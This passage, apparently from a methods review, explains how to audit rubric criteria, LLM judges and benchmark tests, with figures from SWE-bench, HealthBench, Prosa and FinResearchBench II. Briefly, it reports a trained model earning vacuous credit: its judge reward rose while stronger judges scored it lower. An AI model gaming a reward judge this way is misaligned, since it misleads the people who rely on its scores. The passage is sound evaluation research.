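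A lenient judge also makes real differences between models look smaller. Suppose it passes a share *s* of the responses that meet the criterion and a share *f* of those that don't. If a share *t* of a model's responses meet the criterion, the observed pass rate is *ts* + (1 − *t*)*f*. The observed gap between two models is then the true gap multiplied by (*s* − *f*). With *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.80, models that meet the criterion 90% and 50% of the time get pass rates of 93.5% and 87.5%. The 40-point gap shrinks to 6 points, which a small trial could easily miss.

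*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) ran a deletion test on 1,000 responses that had earned credit during a model's training. GPT-5.5 made two copies of each response, one without the content that the criterion required and one without generic statements that didn't help meet it. Fan and Yoon then counted how many copies of each kind the judge still passed.

| Judge | Passes that survived removal of required content | Passes that survived removal of generic statements |
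|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Most passes therefore did not depend on the content that was supposed to earn them. Fan and Yoon call this *vacuous credit*. In one of their examples, a patient with a stent asks how often to have follow-up visits and whether the answer depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passes it.

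These figures may be higher than a team would find with ordinary responses. The model was trained on rewards from the judge's verdicts, so it may have learned to write text that the judge rates highly. Some of the responses may also have lacked the required content from the start. But the effect on scores was real. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench criteria, its reward rose while its score from a panel of three stronger judges fell. Someone who saw only the reward would have thought the model was approaching the ceiling.

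Judges can also fail responses that meet the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Mistral-7B write one response meant to meet a HealthBench criterion and another meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, graded 493 such pairs. It passed the good response and failed the bad one in 37.7% of them, and did the reverse in 17.8%. From their counts, it passed 59% of the good responses and 40% of the bad ones, so (*s* − *f*) was about 0.20. Both models are small and old, and some of the responses may have missed their target despite a manual check. The result is therefore weak evidence about the best current judges, but it shows that a judge can grade very badly and still produce a plausible set of scores.

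### Predicting verdicts from the criterion's text

Bagaria and colleagues also tested whether the text of a criterion predicts the verdict without the response. They collected Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on four models' responses to the HealthBench prompts, with about 43,000 criteria in the main set. For each of the four models, they trained a text classifier on 80% of the criteria and used it to predict the verdicts on the rest. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on passes and on fails, was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Predictions also beat chance on ResearchRubrics, a non-medical benchmark.

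If a criterion's text alone predicts nearly every verdict on it, those verdicts can't depend much on which model wrote the response. This doesn't prove that the judge ignores the responses, because criteria differ in difficulty. A classifier could learn that models usually pass "Answers in English" and usually fail requirements for rare details, and it would then predict even a perfect judge's verdicts fairly well.

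To avoid the problem of difficulty, Bagaria and colleagues kept the response the same and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict reversed as expected in 16.8% of cases for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for LLaMA's. This test is harder to interpret than the one with paired responses. A response that never mentions antibiotics rightly fails both "Recommends antibiotics" and "Recommends against antibiotics", and the judge marked both versions as not met in 82.4% of the Gemma cases. Damaging the response gives a result that is easier to interpret, because only one verdict on the damaged copy is correct.

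### When every model passes

If the judge passes damaged responses, the problem may be the judge or the criterion's wording. Changing one at a time shows which. Fan and Yoon compare "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". A remark about regional differences arguably meets the first, looser wording, so passing it is not a judging error. If the judge rejects the same damaged responses under the stricter wording, the original wording was the problem. If it still passes them, a different judge is worth trying.

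*PReMISE* (2026), a method for auditing rubrics, has three judges vote on five properties of each criterion:

- It measures a single behaviour.
- Its scoring conditions don't contradict each other.
- The judge can decide it from the prompt, the response and any supplied context.
- Its conditions for high and low scores are concrete.
- It is clear when the criterion applies.

The method also involves looking for "fooling" responses, which score high but violate the criterion's intent. A team can write a few of these itself by asking what kind of response would pass with the least effort.

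If the judge and the criterion's wording are both sound, the next thing to check is the prompt. For example, if a prompt ends with "Keep your answer under 100 words" and a criterion requires an answer under 100 words, every capable model will pass. If the team deletes the instruction and the answers grow to 300 words, then the criterion was measuring whether models follow a simple instruction, not whether they are brief without being asked.

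The prompt can also make the task too easy without stating the answer. "My father takes warfarin. Can he take ibuprofen?" draws attention to the interaction between the two drugs. A harder version might list warfarin among six medicines and ask about ibuprofen for a sore knee. If some models fail to warn about bleeding in the harder version, the criterion was fine and the original prompt was too easy.

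It is reasonable to conclude that the models have mastered the skill only after ruling out these explanations. Adding a few weaker models can support that conclusion. If the weaker models fail the criterion and the judge rejects damaged responses, the criterion measures something but is too easy for the original models.

### When every model fails

A quick first check is to grade a reference answer, one that an expert has written or approved. If it passes, at least one response can satisfy the criterion, and the task may just be hard. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a study of grading code without running it, lists three possible explanations for a failure: the requirement is unnecessary, the reference is flawed, or the verdict is wrong. An expert has to read the criterion, the reference and the judge's reasons together to tell which applies.

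Hasanbeig and colleagues make the judge cite evidence for every verdict, because an unfair criterion and a hard one can both have high failure rates. Their procedure then re-examines the evidence behind the failures to decide whether the attempt or the criterion is at fault.

Some tasks are impossible because of errors in their preparation. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports MMLU questions whose original five answer options had been cut to four, leaving out the correct one. Other questions refer to a missing photograph or chart. An expert who tries to answer using only the information the model receives will usually notice such gaps within minutes.

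Criteria that require something the task didn't ask for are harder to spot, because the task looks reasonable and some responses come close to meeting them. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, lists them among rubric failures. The best-documented cases are in coding benchmarks.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. A model is given a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and automated tests that it can't see check whether its fix works. Each test works much like a pass/fail criterion. Three experts reviewed every problem before the benchmark's release in 2024 to try to exclude unfair tests.

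By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any issue they raised.

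| Result of the audit | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require implementation details that the description leaves open | 35.5% |
| Tests check for functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| Total with serious faults | 59.4% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that calls the function something else fails. Another problem comes from a code change that fixed three bugs. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three. In both cases, adding the missing requirement to the prompt would show whether the models can do the work.

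The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, and the audit did not cover the others. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own version of the benchmark, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

A broken item can start to separate models without becoming any fairer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. Since the code and its release notes are public, they were probably in the model's training data. A model with the same coding ability and different training data would have failed. The discrimination statistics could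 still look good, because newer models tend to be both better and more likely to have seen the answers in training.

An audit that starts from failures also misses tests that are too easy to pass. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review fixes that had passed the tests. It reported that the maintainers would not have accepted many of these fixes.

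OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited its 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated pipeline labelled 200 tasks as broken, and human engineers labelled 249. Some had strict tests or missing requirements, as before. Others had tests that covered too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, so they must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the pipeline labelled as broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after the audit.

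### When weaker models do better

A negative item-rest correlation often points to a wrong answer key, as Land and Bikel found, but grader errors can also cause it. Truong and colleagues looked for questions whose results correlated weakly or negatively with the results on other questions, and had experts inspect the 50 most suspicious ones in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the most flawed questions, experts found flaws in 84% of the 50.

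One question in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, asks for the total price of some ice cream, which is 7 dollars. The automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so models were marked wrong for copying the two-decimal format used in the question. Such faults can add up to a large error. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third-lowest on GSM8K before other researchers revised the questions and second-highest afterwards.

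Another example is a prompt in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench that asks, in slang, for a scheming character who is a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". "Bird" here means a woman, and a good model should avoid the stereotype. Models that misunderstood the word wrote stories about actual birds and got better safety scores. Reading five passing responses from weak models would reveal this problem, which checking the judge's consistency would not.

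A criterion may also reward something unrelated to quality. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists format quirks, misleading cues and irrelevant knowledge as examples. If the team suspects length, it can pad a short response that failed with harmless repetition and have the judge grade it again. If the response now passes, the criterion is rewarding length. If it still fails, the criterion may be measuring a real quality that the stronger models lack, such as brevity.

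When several strong models fail a criterion in the same way, it is worth checking whether the reference answer is wrong. Hasanbeig and colleagues revised spreadsheet rubrics after comparing attempts from three model families. Reviewer agents audited 19 of the revisions and found that the reference spreadsheet was wrong in 11 cases. They judged 11 of the revisions improvements and 4 harmful. Some of the harmful revisions accepted a mistake that all three models shared, so agreement among models is not enough to show that the reference is wrong.

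### When verdicts change on repetition

Language-model judges usually give the same verdict when they repeat a judgment. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) collected three independent verdicts on each sampled combination of prompt, response and criterion in three medical and science datasets. All three verdicts matched in 91.9–92.9% of cases. Agreement was high partly because most verdicts were passes, but the figures still give a rough standard, by which a criterion with matching verdicts on only 70% of responses is unusually inconsistent.

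Ambiguous wording is the most likely cause when the judge's explanations rely on different readings of the criterion. In the invented spreadsheet task, the judge might count restyling a header as a modification in one explanation but not in another. Replacing "no other sheet is modified" with "no cell value or formula on another sheet changes" would remove that ambiguity. If the verdicts still change, the judge may lack the information it needs.

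Hasanbeig and colleagues found this problem in their own experiment. The models' spreadsheets contained formulas but no calculated values, so the judge sometimes worked out the results and sometimes relied on old numbers. Overall pass/fail verdicts changed across three gradings for 16.5% of the spreadsheets. With the same rubric and judge, this fell to 9.1% after Excel recalculated the files. The judge also passed fewer wrong spreadsheets.

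Judging the same response repeatedly can miss some instability, so it helps to include responses that differ only in irrelevant ways. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* describes a problem that can be solved by changing one line of settings. The judge gave different verdicts to patches that made this same effective change, and one that also edited the documentation scored only 0.143.

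Stable verdicts can still be wrong. *SoK* warns that a poor rubric can cause the same error on every answer. Repeating the grading therefore can't replace the test with damaged responses.

### Criteria that duplicate one another

Some criteria separate models well individually but add almost no information to one another. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chat prompts. Four judges compared each model's responses with those of a baseline model and scored them for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Averaged over the judges, the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. A model that ranked high on style almost always ranked high on correctness too.

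If these were ordinary correlations, a value of 0.93 would mean that one criterion accounts for 86% of the variance in another. For *k* criteria with the same correlation *r* between every pair, the equivalent number of independent criteria is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Five criteria with *r* = 0.93 are equivalent to 1.06 independent criteria, so a team that dropped four of the five would get nearly the same ranking.

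Item-rest correlations can't reveal this problem, because each of the five criteria would correlate very highly with a rest score made up of four near-copies of it. Finding duplicates requires a table of correlations between every pair of criteria.

The correlations don't show why the criteria correlate. Better models may be better at everything, or the judge may form one general impression and base all five scores on it. Feuer and colleagues had the judges give all the scores in one reply, which makes this halo effect more likely. When the judges scored each criterion separately, the scores changed a lot but the order of the models did not, so scoring everything in one reply can't fully explain the correlations.

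A more direct test is to damage one quality of a response at a time. If the team pads a correct response with repetition, its conciseness score should fall but not its correctness score. If both fall, the judge is not distinguishing between the two criteria. If only the conciseness score falls, the judge can distinguish between them, and the models in the panel happen to be either good at both or bad at both.

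Feuer and colleagues also checked how well the five scores explained each judge's overall verdict. The scores left 26% of the variance in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and up to 90.5% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, so some judges' verdicts depended heavily on something outside the rubric or on chance.

### One criterion from start to finish

Suppose a rubric for the question about warfarin and ibuprofen includes the criterion "Takes the father's other medicines into account". Twelve models give ten responses each, and the judge passes 118 of the 120. The two failures come from different models. The estimated share of variance between models, calculated as before, is zero.

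The team first looks at the two failures and finds that one response was cut off. It then has the judge grade all 120 responses three times, and the verdicts match on 117. Two judges from other model families also pass nearly all the responses. Random verdicts or one unusually lenient judge are therefore unlikely to explain the high pass rate.

Next, the doctor who wrote the criterion reads 30 of the passing responses. The doctor wanted models to ask about medicines besides warfarin, such as aspirin, which also raises the risk of bleeding. Only 14 of the 30 responses do this. The other 16 mention warfarin, which is already in the question.

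The team removes the question about other medicines from those 14 responses, and the judge still passes 13 of them, compared with all 14 control copies. The verdict doesn't depend on what the doctor wanted, but the passes are defensible because warfarin is one of the father's medicines.

To test whether the wording is the problem, the team changes the criterion to "Asks whether the father takes any medicine besides warfarin" and has the same judge grade the same 28 edited copies. The judge now passes 1 of the 14 damaged copies and all 14 controls, which shows that the original wording was the problem and that the judge can apply a precise version.

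When the judge grades the original 120 responses with the new wording, 55 pass. The models' pass rates range from one in ten to nine in ten, and differences between models now account for about 20% of the variance in a single verdict. The item-rest correlation is 0.6, with a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.87, so stronger models probably do better on this criterion, though twelve models are too few to show by how much.

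If the judge had still passed most of the damaged copies under the new wording, the team would have needed a better judge. If the judge had rejected those copies but 118 of the original responses had still passed, the team would have needed a harder prompt, perhaps one in which the son lists his father's medicines and leaves out the aspirin.

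## Removing criteria: the published procedures, their results and what removal changes

Once a team knows why a criterion fails to separate models, the simplest remedy is to delete it. Three procedures published in 2026 delete thousands of criteria at a time, and two of them reportedly widened the gaps between models by more than 40%. Almost all of this increase is arithmetic, because deleting a criterion on which every model scores the same multiplies every difference between scores by the same factor.

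The earlier example with eight models and six criteria shows this on a small scale. Every model passes C1, every model fails C6, and C5 is inverted.

| Criteria in the rubric | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 67% | 67% | 67% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33 points |
| Without C1 and C6 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50 points |
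| Without C1, C5 and C6 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 100 points |

Deleting the two constant criteria increases the spread by 50% but leaves A, B and C tied. Deleting C5 as well puts A and B ahead of C.

### Prosa's five filters

Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, built a benchmark from 1,000 real conversations between Brazilian users and chatbots. GPT-5.2 read three strong models' responses to each conversation, including its own, and wrote 12,920 pass/fail criteria. Its prompt came from recursive rubric decomposition, a method of splitting broad criteria into narrower ones. Sixteen models then answered, and three judges from different families (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4) graded every response. Five filters used the results:

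1. *Trivial* criteria are those that all 16 models pass, by majority vote of the judges.
2. *Impossible* criteria are those that all 16 models fail, by the same vote.
3. *Misaligned* criteria are those that the two highest-scoring models fail and the lowest-scoring model passes, again by majority vote.
4. *Unstable* criteria are those on which GPT-4.1 changes its verdict when it grades Qwen3-30B's response three times.
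5. *Empty* questions are those with no criteria left, and they drop out of the benchmark.

The filters removed 4,512 criteria (35%) and 19 questions, leaving 8,408 criteria. Malaquias Junior and colleagues compared the filtered rubric with the unfiltered one and with a single overall score from 1 to 10.

| | Overall score | All criteria | Filtered criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with identical ranks under the two judges that differ most | 7 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
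| Verdicts on which all three judges agree | not applicable | 87.6% | 83.8% |
| Average gap between neighbouring models (points) | 2.24 | 2.22 | 3.26 |
| Spread (points) | 33.5 | 33.3 | 48.9 |

Most of the improvement in rank agreement came from using separate criteria, before any filtering. If two judges agree on 14 of 16 ranks, they must have swapped the other two models. The average rank correlation between judges was 0.998, the value expected if one judge reversed one pair of neighbouring models. The filters therefore removed one disagreement about the order.

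The last two rows of the table give the same information. Sixteen models have 15 gaps between neighbours, and these add up to the spread, so the average gap is always the spread divided by 15. For a given spread, the average gap would be the same even if 15 models were tied and one was far behind.

Unanimity fell because the filters removed criteria on which the judges had usually agreed, since it is easy to agree about a criterion that every response plainly meets. Based on the published percentages, the judges agreed on about 95% of the verdicts for the removed criteria.

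### FinResearchBench II's two filters

In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared ten commercial products that search for information and write long financial reports. They took 104 questions from users of a real service and collected each product's report on every question. Language models read these 1,040 reports and wrote 14,450 yes-or-no criteria, an average of 139 per question.

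Three judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) graded the reports. The *consistency filter* keeps a criterion only if all three judges agree on all ten reports, and 3,687 criteria passed. The *distinguishability filter* then keeps a criterion only if at least one report passes it and at least one fails it. This removed 1,056 criteria that all ten reports passed and 31 that all ten failed, leaving 2,600 criteria, or 25 per question.

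Before relying on the judges, Luan and colleagues compared them with three financial analysts on 4,052 verdicts. The judges were unanimous on 3,436 of these, and the analysts were also unanimous on 83% of those. Where both groups were unanimous, they gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time. Unanimity among the judges is therefore a good sign that a criterion is clear enough for experts to apply. It is weaker evidence that the criterion matters, because the analysts decided whether reports met the criteria, not whether the criteria were worth having.

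The judges graded all the criteria for a report in a single prompt. In a repeat test of 6,625 verdicts, a judge gave the same answer all three times in 91% of cases. Verdicts on insight were slightly less stable than verdicts on following instructions (90% against 93%).

### How removing constant criteria stretches the scores

Suppose model A passes *a* of *K* criteria and model B passes *b*. The difference between their scores is (*a* − *b*) / *K*. Now remove *T* constant criteria, of which every model passed *c*. A has *a* − *c* passes left and B has *b* − *c*, so the new difference is

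((*a* − *c*) − (*b* − *c*)) / (*K* − *T*) = (*a* − *b*) / (*K* − *T*).

The *c* cancels, and the new difference is the old one multiplied by *K* / (*K* − *T*). This factor is the same for every pair of models, so the ranks cannot change. In a weighted rubric, *K* and *T* count points instead of criteria. If a team reports raw points rather than percentages, the differences do not change.

FinResearchBench II is a clean test of this formula because the consistency filter had already ensured that the 1,087 criteria were constant for every judge. The factor is 3,687 / 2,600 = 1.418. Multiplying the 25.63-point spread before the distinguishability filter by this factor gives 36.35 points, which matches the spread Luan and colleagues report after it. They also report a rank correlation of 1.0 between the rankings before and after the filter, which follows necessarily from the arithmetic.

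If all the criteria removed from Prosa had been constant, the spread would have grown by 54% (12,920 / 8,408 = 1.54). It grew by only 47% because some of them did vary. A criterion can count as trivial by majority vote even if one judge failed a few responses on it. The best model passed about 4,300 more criteria than the worst before filtering and about 4,110 more afterwards. The spread grew only because the total number of criteria fell by a larger proportion than this difference did.

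The formula assumes that the score pools all the criteria. Many benchmarks instead calculate a score for each prompt and average those, so that every prompt counts equally. Constant criteria are rarely spread evenly over the prompts, so each prompt then has its own factor. Luan and colleagues report both kinds of score:

| | Pooled, 3,687 criteria | Pooled, 2,600 criteria | Averaged by question, 3,687 criteria | Averaged by question, 2,600 criteria |
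|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 69.95% | 58.58% | 71.08% | 59.48% |
| Minimax | 47.30% | 26.46% | 48.08% | 25.72% |
| Perplexity | 44.32% | 22.23% | 45.06% | 23.11% |
| Minimax's lead over Perplexity | 2.98 points | 4.23 points | 3.02 points | 2.61 points |

The pooled lead grew by the expected 42%, while the lead averaged by question shrank. Removing constant criteria can even reverse a ranking when scores are averaged this way. Suppose two prompts have ten criteria each. Model A passes two more than model B on the first prompt, and B passes one more than A on the second, so A leads by an average of 5 percentage points. If eight criteria on the second prompt are constant and the team deletes them, B's advantage there becomes one criterion out of two, or 50 points. B now leads by an average of 15 points. A team that averages by prompt should check the ranking again after deleting constant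 criteria.

### Why the ranking is no more certain than before

The uncertainty grows as the gap between two models widens, so a wider gap is not necessarily stronger evidence that one model is better. Applying the paired comparison used earlier for prompts to criteria shows why. Let *S* be the sum of the differences between A's and B's verdicts, and let *Q* be the sum of the squared differences, which is the number of criteria on which the two models got different verdicts.

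The mean difference is *S* / *K*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same paired standard error as before. Here it is √(*Q* − *S*² / *K*) / *K*, because the variance of the differences is *Q* / *K* − (*S* / *K*)². (Miller's formula has *K* − 1 in the variance, which makes almost no difference with hundreds of criteria.) The test statistic is the mean divided by its standard error:

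(*S* / *K*) / (√(*Q* − *S*² / *K*) / *K*) = *S* / √(*Q* − *S*² / *K*).

Both models get the same verdict on a constant criterion, so it adds nothing to *S* or *Q*. Deleting it changes only *K*, which appears in one term that is usually small.

In FinResearchBench II, Kimi passed 132 more criteria than the second-placed product, Doubao. If the two got different verdicts on 600 criteria (an invented figure), the statistic is 132 / √(600 − 132² / 3,687) = 5.41 before the constant criteria are removed and 132 / √(600 − 132² / 2,600) = 5.42 afterwards. Removing them increases the gap in pass rates by 42% but the statistic by only 0.2%. Other plausible values in place of 600 give much the same result. The statistic for McNemar's test, *S* / √*Q*, does not change.

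These statistics are too large in absolute terms, because verdicts on the same response are related. Miller corrects for this by adding up the differences within each group of related questions before squaring them. On one reading benchmark, DROP, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one. For a rubric, the groups are the prompts, and the statistic becomes

*S* / √(Σ (*S*ⱼ − *S* × *K*ⱼ / *K*)²),

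where *S*ⱼ is the sum of the differences on prompt *j* and *K*ⱼ is its number of criteria. If every prompt loses the same share of its criteria, *K*ⱼ / *K* stays the same, so the statistic doesn't move.

The same is true of tests on a whole panel of models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends first testing whether any of the models differ, using a repeated-measures analysis of variance, then comparing pairs with a correction for the number of comparisons. For six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, the first test gave *F* = 4.45. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction, and three after it. If a third of the questions had been constant, deleting them would have raised *F* only to 4.46.

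Removing constant criteria improves some common measures, which can mislead a team. In a test that treats Kimi's and Doubao's scores as independent, the statistic rises from 3.30 on the 3,687 criteria to 3.70 on the remaining 2,600. This unpaired test wrongly treats the shared passes as a source of uncertainty, and deleting them removes part of that error. The saturation index, with its default settings, also falls from 0.39 ("moderate") to 0.23 ("low") for these products, although the removal adds no information about them.

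### Savings in cost and reading time

The benefits of removing constant criteria are lower costs and a rubric that is easier to read. If each verdict needs its own call to the judge, removing 35% of the criteria saves 35% of the calls. The savings are smaller for Prosa and FinResearchBench II, because their judges grade all the criteria for a response in one call and still have to read the whole response.

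A team also has to pay for the trial that identifies the constant criteria. Malaquias Junior and colleagues put the cost of grading 16 models on the filtered benchmark at about $213 for all three judges. Grading a new model on it with the cheapest judge costs about $2.10. Even if cost were proportional to the number of criteria, the unfiltered rubric would cost about $3.20, so filtering would save $1.10 per model. A team would have to grade nearly 200 new models to recover the $213. The trial may still be worth running to find faulty criteria, but the savings alone would not justify it for most teams.

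Removing criteria is easier to defend as a way to make the results readable. Someone who wants to know why one financial report beat another can read 25 criteria on which the products differ instead of the original 139. Removing the constant criteria also lowered Kimi's pass rate from 70% to 59%, although its reports were the same. Luan and colleagues write that the best product still fails more than two-fifths of the final criteria, leaving substantial room for improvement. That fraction depends on how many easy criteria the filter deleted, so it is weak evidence of how good the reports are.

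### Removing inverted and unstable criteria

Deleting inverted or unstable criteria can change the order of the models, but deleting constant ones cannot, because every model gets the same result on them. Suppose that A alone passes 60 of 1,000 criteria and B alone passes 40. *S* is 20, *Q* is 100, and the test statistic is 2.0. If a team deletes ten criteria that only B passed, *S* rises to 30, *Q* falls to 90, and the statistic rises to 3.2. If it instead deletes ten unstable criteria, five that only A passed and five that only B passed, *S* stays at 20 and the statistic rises only to 2.1.

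The jump to 3.2 is legitimate only if the team had a reason to delete those ten criteria besides the fact that B passed them. Prosa takes that reason from the ranking its own criteria produced, while *PReMISE* takes it from human preferences between pairs of responses. *PReMISE* drops a criterion if the preferred response does not score higher on it often enough. Its example is length, which separates many pairs but favours the preferred response only about half the time.

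*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compares five responses from GPT-5.1 with three from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and deletes a criterion if Llama's pass rate is more than 10 percentage points higher than GPT-5.1's. It also deletes criteria that a language model flags as *shallow*, meaning that an evasive or weak response could satisfy them.

To test the result, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked responses from eight other models twice, once with their own rubrics and once with rubrics written by experts. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings for each task.

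| Benchmark | Correlation before deletion | Correlation after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ProfBench (finance, consulting and physics) | 0.358 | 0.405 |
| PRBench (finance and law) | 0.486 | 0.500 |
| HealthBench | 0.360 | 0.371 |
| ACE (everyday consumer tasks) | 0.376 | 0.354 |
| Average | 0.395 | 0.408 |

The average rubric shrank from 31.0 criteria to 26.7. Agreement with the experts improved on three benchmarks and fell on ACE. Most of these changes were no larger than about one standard error of the correlations. In a second round of additions and deletions, the deletion step raised the correlation on all four benchmarks. The evidence favours deleting such criteria, but the benefit is small.

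The effect on a single prompt can be much larger. In one prompt, a user whose friend has severe throat swelling after eating peanuts asks about over-the-counter medicine. The deleted criteria include "Does not reassure the user that the situation can safely be managed at home", which a response could pass by saying almost nothing. The deletions raised the correlation with the experts' ranking of the eight responses from 0.42 to 0.93. Tkachenko and colleagues chose this prompt as an illustration, and correlations over eight responses can change a lot when a few of them swap ranks.

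### Why unanimity discards more criteria as models are added

FinResearchBench II's consistency filter discarded three-quarters of the criteria, even though its judges agreed with one another on most individual verdicts. The reason is that one disagreement on any of the ten reports is enough to remove a criterion. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, work out how the losses grow. If each of three judges makes an independent error with probability ε, they agree on one report when all are right or all are wrong, which has probability

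ρ = (1 − ε)³ + ε³.

The judges agree on all *M* reports with probability ρᴹ. In FinResearchBench II, 25.5% of criteria survived with ten products, so ρ is 0.255^(1/10) = 0.872 and each judge's error rate, ε, is about 4.5%. Judges who are right more than 95% of the time would therefore produce the observed loss. At the same error rate, about 6.5% of criteria would survive with 20 products and 0.4% with 40. Adding judges also reduces the share that survives, to about 10% with five judges and ten products.

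The actual loss of criteria slows as the panel grows, because some criteria are more ambiguous than others. The least clear ones are removed early, and those that remain are easier to judge. Chen and colleagues measured this on 843 FinResearchBench II criteria using subsets of the products.

| Products in the panel | Judges unanimous on every product | Predicted with equal error rates | At least one pass and one fail | Survive both filters |
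|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 77% | 31% | 17% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 57% | 22% |
| 6 | 40% | 46% | 69% | 21% |
| 8 | 33% | 36% | 76% | 20% |
| 10 | 27% | 28% | 81% | 18% |
| 12 | 25% | 22% | 83% | 16% |

The figure of 6.5% for 20 products is therefore probably too low. Chen and colleagues also fitted a version of the formula in which criteria have different error rates. It predicts that about 24% would survive with 20 products, but it overestimates survival with ten, predicting 35% when the measured figure was 27%. The true figure for 20 products is probably between 6.5% and 24%.

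A larger panel also gives each criterion more chances to separate two products, so the fourth column rises as the second falls. The share of criteria that passes both filters peaks at four products. A team that adds models to its panel and reruns these filters will get a different rubric even with the same starting criteria and judges.

Requiring the judges to be unanimous also favours criteria that every product passes or every product fails. With ten products, 81% of all the criteria had at least one pass and one fail, compared with only 66% of the criteria with unanimous judges (18% out of 27%). The judges agree most easily when every report clearly passes. Some of the variation in the discarded criteria is surely judging error, but the filter probably also removes useful criteria because a few reports were borderline.

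### CalibratedRubric's agreement threshold

CalibratedRubric replaces unanimity with an estimate of how often the judges agree on a criterion. If they are unanimous on *n* of *N* responses, the estimate is

(*n* + 1) / (*N* + 2).

This estimate is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, assuming every value was equally likely before any responses were seen. The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate toward 0.5 when there are few responses, so two agreements out of two give 0.75 rather than 1. In its strictest setting, the procedure keeps a criterion if the estimate is at least 0.80.

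With ten responses, the threshold allows one disagreement, because (9 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.83 while (8 + 1) / 12 = 0.75. With 20 responses, it allows three. If the judges agree on each response with probability 0.872, as in the calculation above, about 63% of criteria pass with ten models and 75% with 20. Requiring unanimity would keep 25.5% with ten models and 6.5% with 20, so the threshold prevents the rubric from shrinking as models are added.

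Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on legal tasks with human verdicts. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.604 to 0.743 for the judges' majority against the human verdicts. It also rose on two sets of financial criteria, from 0.85 to 0.97 and from 0.88 to 0.97, but the reference verdicts there came from a language model. The rule kept fewer than half of the criteria in both financial sets, 286 of 624 and 81 of 195. On the legal tasks, the judges' agreement predicted the human verdicts rather poorly. The correlation between a criterion's estimate and its agreement with the reference was 0.13, compared with almost 0.6 on the financial criteria.

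The procedure needs at least three judges. With two, any agreement is unanimous, so when they disagree there is no majority to settle the disagreement or show which judge is the outlier. On HealthBench and another benchmark with only two judges, the threshold brought no improvement.

### Choosing criteria by information

The next step chooses a small set from the criteria that pass the threshold. Chen and colleagues fit an item response model and estimate each criterion's information at 41 levels of ability. They then add criteria one at a time, and new information counts for less at levels where the rubric already has plenty, because taking the most informative criteria could produce many that are informative at the same level. The procedure maximises the average of log(1 + information) over the ability levels, with more weight on levels near the middle.

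Suppose the rubric already has 10 units of information at one level and 0.5 at another. A criterion that adds 0.5 units at the first level raises log(1 + information) there by log(11.5 / 11) = 0.04. A second criterion that adds 0.5 units at the other level raises it there by log(2 / 1.5) = 0.29. If the levels have equal weight, the procedure ranks the second criterion higher, which helps separate models that the rubric still measures poorly.

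To test the selection, Chen and colleagues split the criteria randomly in half, chose from one half and compared the resulting ranking with the models' abilities estimated from the other. On financial questions that ask for a decision, it took 49 chosen criteria or 131 random ones to reach a rank correlation of 0.95. On questions that ask for evidence, it took 28 chosen criteria or 51 random ones.

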